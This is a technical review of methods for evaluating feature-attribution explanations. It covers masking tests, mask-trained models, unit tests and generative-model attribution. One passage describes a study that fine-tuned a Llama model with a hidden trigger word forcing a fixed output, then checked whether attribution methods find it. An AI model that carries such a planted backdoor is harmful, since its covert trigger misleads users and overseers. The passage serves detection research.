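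simulatability = F1 of the agent with explanations − F1 of the agent without them

Here F1 measures agreement with the original model's predictions, and a larger gain from adding explanations is better. For BERT on SNLI, the agent scored 84.7% without explanations and 88.9% with span pairs from integrated gradients, a gain of 4.2 points.

The study presents the explanations to the agent in two ways. One puts angle brackets around the selected words in the text and numbers them by rank. The other leaves the text unchanged and appends the selected words at the end. The main results use the brackets, which avoid repeating words and lengthening the input.

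Agents are much cheaper than human participants, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' results correlated with human studies. But the agent receives explanations during testing as well as training. In the thesis that reprints the study, Sun acknowledges that explanations written in sentences can reveal the predicted label, and argues that highlights are safe because they contain only words from the input. But if a method tends to highlight matching words for entailment and opposites for contradiction, the agent can learn to infer the label from the choice of words.

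### Complexity

To calculate complexity, the study divides the absolute value of each score by the total, which gives each unit a share Pᵢ, and then computes the entropy of the shares:

complexity = −Σᵢ Pᵢ × ln Pᵢ

The result is 0 when one unit has the entire score and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k units have equal scores. Lower is better, assuming readers can take in an explanation more easily if a few units stand out. Here k is the number of span pairs found in the input, and the other formats use their top k scores.

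Complexity does not measure whether the attribution scores are right. In the four-token example, IG has a complexity of 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39, because it spreads the credit over all four tokens. Occlusion has a complexity of 0.64. The gradient has a complexity of 0, the best possible value, because it gives all the credit to d, the token with the least influence.

### How the formats compared

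The study compares the formats in 12 cases, one for each combination of three methods, two datasets and two models. The table shows how often each format had the best score. The counts for comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from the study's text, and the others come from its tables of scores.

| Property | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
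| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human annotations, by token | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability, with brackets | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Span pairs lead on every measure except comprehensiveness, where they never come first. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include extra words that make the phrase coherent but don't affect the prediction. Because every format gets the same number of tokens, each of these words takes the place of one that might have affected the prediction.

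The two versions of the study report the same counts for comprehensiveness and sufficiency but emphasise different findings. The preprint's abstract highlights that single tokens are the most faithful format and that token and span pairs help more with simulation. In the conference version, Sun and colleagues stress that span pairs do best on most properties, and they add that not every application needs comprehensiveness, because people prefer simple explanations with few causes. Someone using explanations to find out what a model relied on might well give comprehensiveness more weight than the conference version does.

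The lead in human agreement is also less impressive when compared with the random ranking. Span pairs beat the random ranking in only 7 of 12 cases, token pairs in 8, and single tokens in 2 (both with attention on SNLI).

Span pairs' lead in simulatability depends on how the study presents the explanation to the agent. When the study appends the words to the text instead of bracketing them, span pairs come first in 8 cases, down from 10. For BERT alone, the number falls from five of six to two. The largest gain in the study, 8.3 points, comes from single tokens scored by Shapley values for BART on SNLI. Appending the same tokens reduces the gain to 3.4 points.

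Many of the differences in simulatability are also small. The agents learn from part of the test sample and are tested on the rest, which is at most about 4,000 texts. Even with all 4,000, a score of around 87% would have a standard error of about half a point. The tables give one value per combination, without repeated runs.

### How the methods compared

Sun and colleagues conclude that the method significantly affects most properties, but they don't give a statistical test for this conclusion. The next table shows how often each method had the best score across 12 cases, this time combining three formats, two datasets and two models.

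| Property | Shapley values | Attention | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human annotations, by token | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Simulatability, with brackets | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Complexity | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A different method scores best on each property, and the best method often depends on the model. Attention has the lowest complexity in six cases, all for BERT. For BART, IG has the lowest complexity for both kinds of pairs, and Shapley values have the lowest for single tokens.

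Attention and Shapley values did better than IG on comprehensiveness in all formats. For single tokens, attention was best for BERT and Shapley values were best for BART. Token pairs scored with the IG variant mostly did worse than the random ranking. Span pairs built from the same scores always did better than the random ranking, possibly because averaging over several token pairs cancels some of the errors. The methods showed no clear trend on sufficiency.

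IG's weak comprehensiveness is hard to interpret because the study's description of IG doesn't specify the reference input or how the scores for the embedding dimensions are combined into one score per token. Either choice could account for part of the result. For token pairs, the result comes from Layer-wise Attention Attribution and may not hold for IG on embeddings.

Some statements in the text also disagree with the tables. According to the text, IG is consistently the best method for simulatability with span pairs, but with brackets this is true only for BERT on SNLI. For BART, IG has the smallest gain on both datasets (1.8 points on FEVER, compared with 7.2 for Shapley values). The text also describes Shapley values as the worst at matching the pairs that people linked. That is true for BERT, but for BART on FEVER, Shapley values are the best for span pairs (22.9%, compared with 20.7%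 for attention and 18.7% for IG).

### Which effect is larger?

The averages and ranges below are rough calculations from Sun and colleagues' tables of scores. The study doesn't report these figures or compare the sizes of the effects of method and format.

The worked example uses agreement with human annotations for BART on SNLI, measured as average precision over tokens and given in percent. For token pairs and span pairs, the study first splits the explanation into its tokens.

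| | Shapley values | Attention | IG | Format average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 65.7 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Token pairs | 84.9 | 75.9 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| Span pairs | 80.2 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
| Method average | 76.9 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 77.3 |

The averages differed by up to 4.5 points between methods (75.3 to 79.8) and by up to 12.3 points between formats (70.0 to 82.3). Changing the format therefore made almost three times as much difference on average as changing the method.

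The method that agrees best with people here depends on the format, though the averages don't show this. Attention is the best method for single tokens and the worst for both kinds of pairs. Moving from single tokens to token pairs adds 19 points for Shapley values but only 2 for attention. The format accounts for 69% of the variation among the nine scores (measured as the sum of their squared distances from the overall average), the method for 8%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 23%.

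For BERT on the same dataset, the proportions are almost reversed. The method accounts for 67% of the variation, the format for 12% and the combinations for 21%.

The next table gives the ranges for every measure with published values. The last column leaves out single tokens and compares token pairs with span pairs. Agreement by pair measures whether an explanation links the same words or phrases as people did, and single-token explanations cannot link words or phrases.

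| Measure | Model and dataset | All formats: method / format | Pairs only: method / format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement by token, points | BERT, SNLI | 5.0 / 2.2 | 4.1 / 0.9 |
| | BERT, FEVER | 4.0 / 10.6 | 4.4 / 1.1 |
| | BART, SNLI | 4.5 / 12.3 | 8.3 / 2.6 |
| | BART, FEVER | 6.0 / 11.7 | 6.2 / 1.0 |
| Human agreement by pair, points | BERT, SNLI | – | 17.6 / 8.6 |
| | BERT, FEVER | – | 12.4 / 13.3 |
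| | BART, SNLI | – | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| | BART, FEVER | – | 3.0 / 14.8 |
| Simulatability with brackets, points | BERT, SNLI | 1.4 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 1.9 |
| | BERT, FEVER | 0.3 / 2.1 | 1.5 / 1.1 |
| | BART, SNLI | 2.2 / 3.1 | 0.2 / 3.1 |
| | BART, FEVER | 5.2 / 0.9 | 4.8 / 0.8 |
| Complexity | BERT, SNLI | 0.71 / 0.12 | 0.93 / 0.06 |
| | BERT, FEVER | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.38 / 0.48 |
| | BART, SNLI | 0.24 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.57 |
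| | BART, FEVER | 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.48 |

With all formats included, the format has a larger range than the method in 9 of 12 rows. The method often has a large effect too, and for BERT on SNLI its effect is larger than the format's in both human agreement and complexity.

The calculation leaves out comprehensiveness and sufficiency because the study shows them only as bar charts, and the values don't appear in either version of the paper or in Sun's thesis. It therefore covers none of the faithfulness results, which matter most to someone choosing between methods. The code is public, so it should be possible to recompute the values.

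### Why the format effect may be overstated

Moving from single tokens to token pairs changes the scoring algorithm as well as the format. For IG, any difference between the two rows could come from Layer-wise Attention Attribution. For Shapley values, it could come from measuring each token only when its partner is present.

Comparing token pairs with span pairs tests the format more cleanly, because the span scores come directly from the token-pair scores. Here, scores have a larger range across formats than across methods in only 4 of the same 12 rows. On human agreement by token, the format's effect falls to between 0.9 and 2.6 points, and the range across methods is larger in all four rows. Most of the apparent format effect on this measure therefore comes from the difference between single tokens and pairs of any kind.

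The human annotations may also favour pair explanations. FEVER has no single-token highlights, so Sun and colleagues extracted tokens from the links that people drew between words in the claim and words in the evidence. Those tokens always come from both texts, as do the tokens in any pair explanation. A single-token method can place all its top tokens in one text, and this lowers its score even if the model relied mainly on that text.

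Random rankings also score differently in each format. For BERT on FEVER, they score 67.5% with span pairs, 65.9% with token pairs and 63.1% with single tokens. Subtracting the random score from each format's average reduces the range across formats in token-level human agreement from 10.6 to 6.8 points. For BART on FEVER, the range falls from 11.7 to 3.6 points, less than the 6.0-point range across methods, but for BART on SNLI it rises from 12.3 to 13.1.

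The correction has a larger effect on agreement by pair. On SNLI, span pairs have higher raw scores than token pairs for both models. After subtraction, token pairs score higher, by 1.8 points for BERT and 8.4 points for BART, because randomly chosen span pairs match the human links much more often than randomly chosen token pairs. On FEVER, span pairs still score higher after subtraction, by 4.2 points for BERT and 6.7 points for BART.

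The random scores also indicate how much the set-up alone can affect the results. On SNLI, random span pairs agree with people at 77.0% for BERT and 70.0% for BART. A random ranking contains no information about either model, so this 7-point gap must come from chance or from details such as how each tokenizer splits words and how many span pairs the clustering finds. The gap is larger than every range across methods in token-level human agreement when all three formats are included.

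The comparison of pairs is also biased, because it tends to make the method's effect look larger than the format's. There are three methods and two formats, and the range of three averages tends to be wider than the range of two. The method averages are also noisier, since each comes from two scores and each format average comes from three. If the scores were pure noise, the method's range would be about 1.8 times the format's on average. Differences such as 1.5 against 1.1 (simulatability for BERT on FEVER) and 7.6 against 6.1 (agreement by pair for BART on SNLI) are therefore too small to mean much, while 8.3 against 2.6 (agreement by token for BART on SNLI) is harder to dismiss.

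Occlusion would allow a cleaner experiment, because it masks a unit and records the change in output in the same way for a token, a pair or a span. Longer units would tend to score higher because masking them removes more text, so the comparison would still need to equalise the number of tokens masked. Occlusion would also fill a gap in this study, which uses Shapley values as its perturbation method and IG as its only gradient-based method.

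## Checking whether a faithfulness ranking can be trusted

Most of the faithfulness results so far come from masking tests, and a method can do well on such a test without being faithful. The model may react to masked text mainly because it has never processed anything like it. The range of possible scores may depend on the model, or the test may repeat the method's own calculation. Another faithfulness measure may rank the same methods differently.

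### Masked inputs unlike anything in training

Masked language models such as BERT pretrain on text with about 12% to 15% of the tokens masked, but a masking test can hide up to 100%. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that a model probably forgets how to interpret masks during fine-tuning on unmasked text. When they masked whole inputs, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always predicting the most common class.

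Critics of masking tests often argue that a model's confidence could fall because the masked text is unusual rather than because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument fails for a single trained model. They reason that changing the words clearly caused the prediction to change, and that a model trained to handle masks would be a different model from the one being explained.

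Their own objection is that the scores then depend on things an explanation should not reflect. Suppose BERT is trained to predict the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Occlusion replaces the word with a mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for a mask token alone. No training example contained a mask token, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Two models trained this way could agree on every real word and still produce different explanations.

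Some replacements are less disruptive than others. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa and measured how accurate the models remained. Mask tokens preserved accuracy well, as did blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens. For BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Using zeros may therefore have contributed to occlusion's poor results in 2020.

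### Score limits that depend on the model

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible scores on a masking test depend on how the model works internally. The same score can therefore be excellent for one model and mediocre for another.

The four-token example illustrates this. IG's ranking has an average comprehensiveness of 0.80, which is the best any ranking can achieve for that model, and the worst possible ranking scores 0.27. Now take a linear model with the same output of 1.6:

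f = a + 0.4b + 0.1c + 0.1d

Gradient times input, IG and occlusion all rank a first and b second, with c and d tied. Removing the top one, two and three tokens lowers the output by 1.0, 1.4 and 1.5, an average of 1.30. The worst ranking averages 0.30. IG finds the best possible ranking for both models, but comparing its raw scores makes it seem to explain the linear model much better.

A simple way to normalise a score is to subtract the lowest possible value and divide by the range. IG then scores 1 for both models, while occlusion scores 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Normalising can't change the order of the methods for one model and one input, but it matters for claims that compare raw scores between models, such as the 2020 finding that CNNs are easier to explain than BERT.

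Finding the exact limits requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which means about a million passes for a text of 20 tokens. *Normalized AOPC* acknowledges how much computation this takes and calls for faster measures.

### Tests that repeat the method's own calculation

When one token is removed, comprehensiveness equals that token's occlusion score, provided both use the same output and the same replacement. No other method can then pick a single token that scores higher than occlusion's top token. This is not guaranteed when two or more tokens are removed, because tokens can be redundant, as a and b are in the four-token example. But the first few tokens still count heavily in an average across cut-offs.

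Other methods can benefit in the same way. IG should do better on a test that replaces removed parts with values from IG's reference input, and LIME should do better on a test that alters texts the way LIME does.

The test could use a different replacement, but Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means something only relative to its reference and its changes to the input. If they are right, such a test partly measures something the method was not meant to measure, and it can penalise a method whose attributions are correct for its own reference and changes. No replacement is neutral, so a ranking is more convincing if it holds for several.

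### Measures that disagree

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) shows how two similar tests can reach opposite conclusions. ROAR (remove and retrain), an established test for image models, removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better because it means the removed pixels contained the useful information. The second test keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy is better.

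Cai and colleagues applied both tests to the plain gradient, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They removed 90% of the pixels from images in three small datasets. All three methods did worse than a random ranking on ROAR. When the new model trained on the pixels each method ranked highest, IG consistently did best.

They attribute the conflict to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest scores first, which leaves pixels with large negative scores that can contain a lot of information about the object. A part of a kite can raise the "kite" logit and still get a negative score if it raises the logits of other classes more, which lowers the probability of "kite". The new model learns to recognise kites from the parts that are left. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed pixels by absolute score instead, and accuracy fell 6% below that of random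 removal.

The paper also proposes a version that adjusts only the model's final layer, using 10% of the training data, and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. The table gives the area between two accuracy curves, one for removing the features with the lowest scores first and one for removing those with the largest absolute scores first. A larger area is better, and a random ranking should score about zero.

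| Dataset and model | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 26.01 | – | 72.48 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.44 | – | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | – | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 13.04 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 2.14 | 3.31 |

IG beats the plain gradient in every row, but on the Swin transformer it is barely better than chance. Cai and colleagues suggest that the output may stay flat along most of the path, or that the contributions of different pixels may cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs at 1 and a zero reference, IG scores both inputs 0. Occlusion scores each −1, because setting either to zero raises the output from 0 to 1.

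These results are weaker evidence for IG than they appear. Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that IG would win, and they treat its win as a sign that the new test works, so the win isn't independent evidence that IG is best. Their test also removes pixels by setting them to IG's reference values, which may favour IG. They did not test occlusion.

### Models trained to accept masks

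The most direct remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on masked text. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. Accuracy on unmasked texts did not fall on average, though training took roughly twice as many epochs. In a statistical test on the models' internal activations, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only after this kind of training.

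The test compares gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and occlusion. It masks the top-scored tokens, recalculates the scores on the masked text, masks the next group, and repeats until every token is masked. Recalculating matters because a redundant word can become important once the word that duplicates it is masked. For each method, the table gives the area between the performance curve for random masking and the method's own curve, in percent, so higher is better. The bAbI-2 dataset contains questions about short artificial stories.

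| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| IG, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |

On SST-2, occlusion ranks first, IG second and gradients last. Occlusion and gradients held the opposite positions in the 2020 masking tests. On bAbI-2, occlusion and IG are tied. Madsen and colleagues report that perturbation methods were consistently the most faithful across their datasets.

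Most of this reversal comes from whether the scores keep their signs. With absolute scores, the three methods are close together on SST-2 and almost identical on bAbI-2. Signed scores have an advantage because removing only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong label, so performance falls below what it would be with no text. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make comparing signed with absolute scores unfair. In the 2020 study, though, signed scores did worse, and neither study explains why.

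It is also unclear how much of the change comes from training on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness on models with ordinary training because they consider that measurement invalid. Unlike the 2020 test, theirs recalculates the scores, and occlusion now masks tokens just as the test does. Training on masked inputs makes them familiar to the model, but it does not remove this match between occlusion and the test.

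Hase and colleagues provide a before-and-after comparison, though with LIME rather than occlusion. For each dataset, they trained ten copies of BERT in the ordinary way and ten more on a mixture of complete texts and texts with most of the tokens removed. The second group was 0.7 points less accurate on average. LIME beat IG on both measures with both kinds of training, on all five datasets in their main results. The next table gives LIME's lead in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

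| Dataset | Lead in sufficiency: ordinary / mask-trained | Lead in comprehensiveness: ordinary / mask-trained |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 23.8 / 5.8 | 48.2 / 32.1 |
| BoolQ | 18.6 / 10.6 | 35.2 / 24.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 17.3 / 11.9 | 21.1 / 13.1 |
| FEVER | 10.0 / 4.6 | 16.1 / 8.4 |
| MultiRC | 18.4 / 10.6 | 24.2 / 16.7 |

LIME stays ahead in all ten comparisons, but its lead shrinks in each. Unfamiliar inputs therefore seem to have exaggerated the difference between the two methods without creating it.

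The model has to be trained on masks before anyone explains it. If a classifier is already in use, a mask-trained copy is a different model, so a ranking measured on the copy may not apply to the original.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also give the model a cue whose importance they know in advance. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings and colleagues added artificial cues to real datasets and checked whether attribution methods could find them. Madsen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and they conclude that such results don't transfer to other models and datasets.

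Another reason to doubt that success on planted cues carries over to ordinary text is that a planted cue is usually a single feature that decides the prediction by itself, which is the easiest case for occlusion. Ordinary text contains redundant words, which occlusion can miss. Failure on a planted cue is more informative than success, because a method that can't find one decisive word is unlikely to do better when the evidence is spread over several.

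Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, tested a planted cue in a generative model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer any prompt containing the rare word "bumfuzzle" with one particular Chinese character. They made two versions, and both respond to the trigger every time. The first is otherwise about as capable as the original model, with 50.8% accuracy on school mathematics problems compared with the original's 49.8%. They trained the second more aggressively on the trigger, and its accuracy fell to 8.0%.

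The table shows roughly what share of the positive attribution falls on the trigger, where 1 is ideal.

| Method | Capable version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Occlusion scores perfectly on one version of the model but assigns the planted cue very little attribution on the other, although the cue and the response are the same. Perhaps removing other words from the prompt also changes the probability of the response in the more capable model, which would spread the scores over the whole prompt. A perfect result on a planted cue may therefore not hold for another model, even one with the same cue.

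The order of the methods is the same in both columns, with occlusion ahead of IG. This agrees with the results on mask-trained models. But the differences in the first column are smaller than the variation between prompts, and the study reports no results for a random ranking or the plain gradient.

Lee and colleagues also planted a shortcut in images by pairing certain backgrounds more often with certain shapes. For a CNN, 95% of the IG attribution fell on the shape with balanced backgrounds, compared with 53% with the shortcut. Gradient times input changed by a similar amount. The attributions from both methods therefore shifted when the model began to use the background. For a vision transformer trained on balanced backgrounds, only 68% of the IG attribution fell on the shape. This test can't show whether IG was wrong or the transformer used the background, because its correct answer is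 where the evidence ought to be, which may differ from what the model used.

### Unit tests with known attributions

Lee and colleagues apply the idea of unit tests, which software developers use to check one small function at a time, to attribution. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network has one known behaviour. The table gives the mean squared error between each method's scores and the correct ones, so lower is better.

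| Behaviour | Gradient times input | IG | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| A value of zero affects the output | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

IG is at least as accurate as gradient times input on all six tests, which fits the results on mask-trained models. The comparison doesn't include occlusion, but occlusion would get a perfect score on at least two of the tests, the weighted sum and the one with meaningful zeros. This is because Lee and colleagues define most of the correct scores as the change in output when they set a feature to zero, which on those two tests is exactly the occlusion score.

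Even when a network is fully known, the correct attribution depends on a convention. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch c is off and 3 when it is on, and both inputs are 1, so the output is 3. Under the benchmark's definition, x is set to zero first, which reduces the output to 0. Setting c to zero then changes nothing, so the correct scores are 3 for x and 0 for c. Shapley values average over both orders and give 2 for x and 1 for c. This division is just as reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

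The test with meaningful zeros is meant to check that a feature gets credit when its value of zero affects the output, as when a heart rate of zero determines a diagnosis. But by the printed definition, the correct score for that feature is zero, because setting a zero to zero changes nothing. IG's perfect result shows that it matched this definition, not that it gave the heart rate any credit.

The tests are more useful for finding software errors. DeepLIFT, a method related to gradients, should ignore features that affect all classes equally. The version in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9 when tested for this property. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that the library applied to the wrong output. When they corrected that step, the error fell to zero.

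### Optimising the measure directly

If a masking score is a good measure of faithfulness, one could skip attribution formulas and search directly for the tokens that give the best score. Hase and colleagues tried this with several search procedures. The simplest procedure tests random sets of tokens and keeps the set that scores best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when both methods were limited to about 1,000 passes per explanation.

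Hase and colleagues' SNLI results show why such scores need careful interpretation. For BERT with ordinary training, random search achieved a sufficiency of −1.5 points, so the model was slightly more confident with only the selected tokens than with the whole text. For mask-trained BERT, the figure was 15.4, which is much worse. The researchers explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find fragments that push the model's confidence to an extreme. The search found tokens that produce high confidence in isolation, but the model may not have relied on them when it processed the whole text.

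*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) optimises the faithfulness score for image classifiers. This score is the area under an insertion curve minus the area under a deletion curve. The insertion curve tracks the classifier's output as pixels are added one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and the deletion curve tracks it as they are removed in the same order. The paper's method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels. During training, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to keep the classifier's original prediction as probable as possible.

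Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422, IG 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. RISE measures the classifier's output on many randomly masked copies of an image. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Once trained, Ra-NEM predicts a ranking in a single step without checking it against the classifier, so it can select the wrong area.

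Another of the study's comparisons lists a larger gap on ResNet50, with 0.607 for Ra-NEM and 0.374 for IG. But its scores for IG and two other gradient methods are probably not ResNet50 results, because they are identical to those methods' averages over all four classifiers.

Ra-NEM's high score shows that the training worked and that the network can rank pixels in new images. The score is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the test replaces pixels with zeros or a blurred image, and Ra-NEM trained with both. Møller and colleagues also tried random noise, and Ra-NEM still scored higher than RISE and IG on the classifier they tested, but noise was the third replacement used in training. A replacement not used in training would be a harder test.

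Two of their other checks depend less on the training objective. Ra-NEM's rankings changed less than those of the other methods after small changes to the image. They changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised, with an average correlation of only 0.051 between the old and new rankings. The randomisation result rules out that Ra-NEM just outlines the object whatever the classifier does, but it doesn't establish that the classifier used the selected pixels.

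A ranking with the best possible score can also make poor choices at particular cut-offs. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area gives the best set of features of every size, but only if each best set contains the next smaller one. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models. In the four-token example, the best single token to remove is c, while the best pair is a and b, so no ranking can be right at both sizes.

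Optimised scores are still useful for estimating how much attribution methods could improve. Madsen and colleagues used a search that optimises their own measure, and it scored 56.4 on SST-2, compared with 51.6 for signed occlusion and 31.8 for signed IG. On bAbI-2 it scored 41.1, less than a point above both methods. By this measure, a better attribution method could gain very little on bAbI-2, and occlusion is already close to the best score the search found on SST-2.

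## Testing the comparison on generative and image models

Most of the text experiments so far used classifiers of about BERT's size that choose between two or three labels. Generative language models generate their answers token by token and often take much longer inputs. Researchers also apply the same methods to images and to components inside a model.

### Choosing what to explain in generated text

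A classifier produces one logit per label, but a generative model produces one for every token in its vocabulary at each step of its answer. The experimenter therefore has to choose which logits the attribution method should explain.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club. The prompt contains a false passage that places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", one can explain either the logit for that token or the difference between it and the logit for "Newport", the answer the model gives without the passage. Suppose masking "headquarters" lowers both logits by 3. Occlusion then gives the word a score of 3 for the single logit but 0 for the difference, because the word helps the model name a place without favouring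 either one.

For a longer response y to a prompt x, the usual target is the log-probability of the whole response:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The response has to stay fixed while the method changes the prompt, so that the scores are based on probabilities of the same text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does this for six models. It tests both greedy responses, which take the most probable token at each step, and sampled ones, but uses only seven prompts.

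The target also affects how much computation each method needs. A model computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed response in one forward pass. With a prompt of 700 tokens and a response of 100, occlusion therefore needs 701 forward passes, whether it explains the whole response or each token separately. IG with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes to explain the whole response, but 5,000 backward passes to explain all 100 tokens separately. Occlusion is therefore slower than IG for a single target but can be faster for many.

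### Tests with a known source

Sun and colleagues designed their test so that they would know which part of the prompt the model had used. They first asked the model each question without a passage, then kept only passages that contradicted its answer. If the model gave the passage's answer when shown the passage, it must have taken the answer from there.

The test has four scenarios: one contradictory passage, one irrelevant passage, two contradictory passages, and one of each kind. The questions come from four datasets, and the five models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Occlusion replaces each token with padding, and IG takes 10 steps from an all-padding reference input. The study also tests attention and a new method, MechLight, which finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

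The first two columns of results show how much the top five scores reduce uncertainty about the source of the answer. 100% would mean the scores always reveal the source. The last column shows the mean reciprocal rank of the answer token, which is 1 if the token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The study gives the missing values only in charts.

| Method | Passage or memory? | Which of two passages? | Rank of the answer token, one passage |
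|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| IG | about 9% | – | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | – | 0.147 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |

Occlusion is about twice as informative as IG about whether the model used the passage, but IG is much better at finding the answer within it. This may be because occlusion measures the effect of removing one word from an otherwise intact prompt, while IG measures the difference from a prompt with neither question nor passage. IG's scores may therefore reflect what the model needs to produce any answer. Occlusion's low score in the last column comes partly from the long passages, which may mention the answer more than once, so masking one mention would change little.

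IG may have done worse than it could have, because ten steps is a small number and padding is a questionable reference for models that generate text from left to right. MechLight may have had an unfair advantage, because it selects its attention head by one rule when the answer came from the passage and by another when it came from memory, so the scores could reveal the source through the choice of head.

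The known sources are also less certain when a model answers from memory. A model that answers "Newport" may have processed the passage and overridden it, in which case an attribution method should give the passage some weight.

Sun and colleagues ran ordinary masking tests on two of the models and two of the datasets as well. Occlusion was ahead of IG in 12 of 16 comparisons, but by less than 2% in all but one of them. Masking tests barely distinguished two methods that differ clearly when the source is known. (The published values can't be falls in log-probability, as the definition implies. A fall of 843.7, occlusion's score for one model, would leave a probability of practically zero, so the values are useful only for comparing methods.)

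All the methods showed a position bias. With two long passages, occlusion and IG tended to favour the later one, next to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't change this. The researchers can't tell whether the bias comes from the models or the methods.

They also inspected 50 cases per dataset in which the model copied its answer from the passage but the explanation's top five tokens didn't include it. On the two datasets with short passages, about a third of these explanations highlighted punctuation or generic words such as "the", much as some methods highlighted full stops in e-SNLI.

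Even at this scale, occlusion was so slow that the researchers used at most 1,000 questions per scenario from each dataset with long passages. The longest single passages average about 705 characters, or perhaps 150 tokens. The study doesn't name the unit, but its example sentences fit characters and not tokens.

### Removal tests on Llama and Mistral

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared gradients and IG with value zeroing on larger models. Value zeroing sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect, so it is the method in the study most similar to occlusion.

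The deletion test removes 5% of the tokens at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and measures how often the predicted label changes, with more changes being better. The insertion test adds tokens in the same order, so fewer changes are better. The table gives averages over two film-review datasets and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The times are for one film review with Llama.

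| Method | Deletion: Llama 8B / Mistral 7B (higher is better) | Insertion: Llama 8B / Mistral 7B (lower) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.231 / 0.238 | 0.213 / 0.224 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 / 0.259 | 0.152 / 0.140 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 / 0.260 | 0.144 / 0.143 | 0.63 |
| IG, 16 steps | 0.245 / 0.252 | 0.153 / 0.152 | 6.45 |
| Value zeroing | 0.286 / 0.283 | 0.150 / 0.162 | 45.20 |

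Integrated gradients takes ten times as long as gradient × input and does slightly worse in all four comparisons, in line with the LLaMA result in *Jacobian Scopes*.

Value zeroing has the best deletion scores, but only because of the film reviews. On BoolQ with Llama, it scored 0.249 on deletion, compared with 0.296 for the plain gradient, and its insertion score was close to that of the random ranking. The same reversal occurs with Mistral. Text length is unlikely to explain it, since value zeroing clearly beats the gradient methods on one of the film-review datasets that also has long texts.

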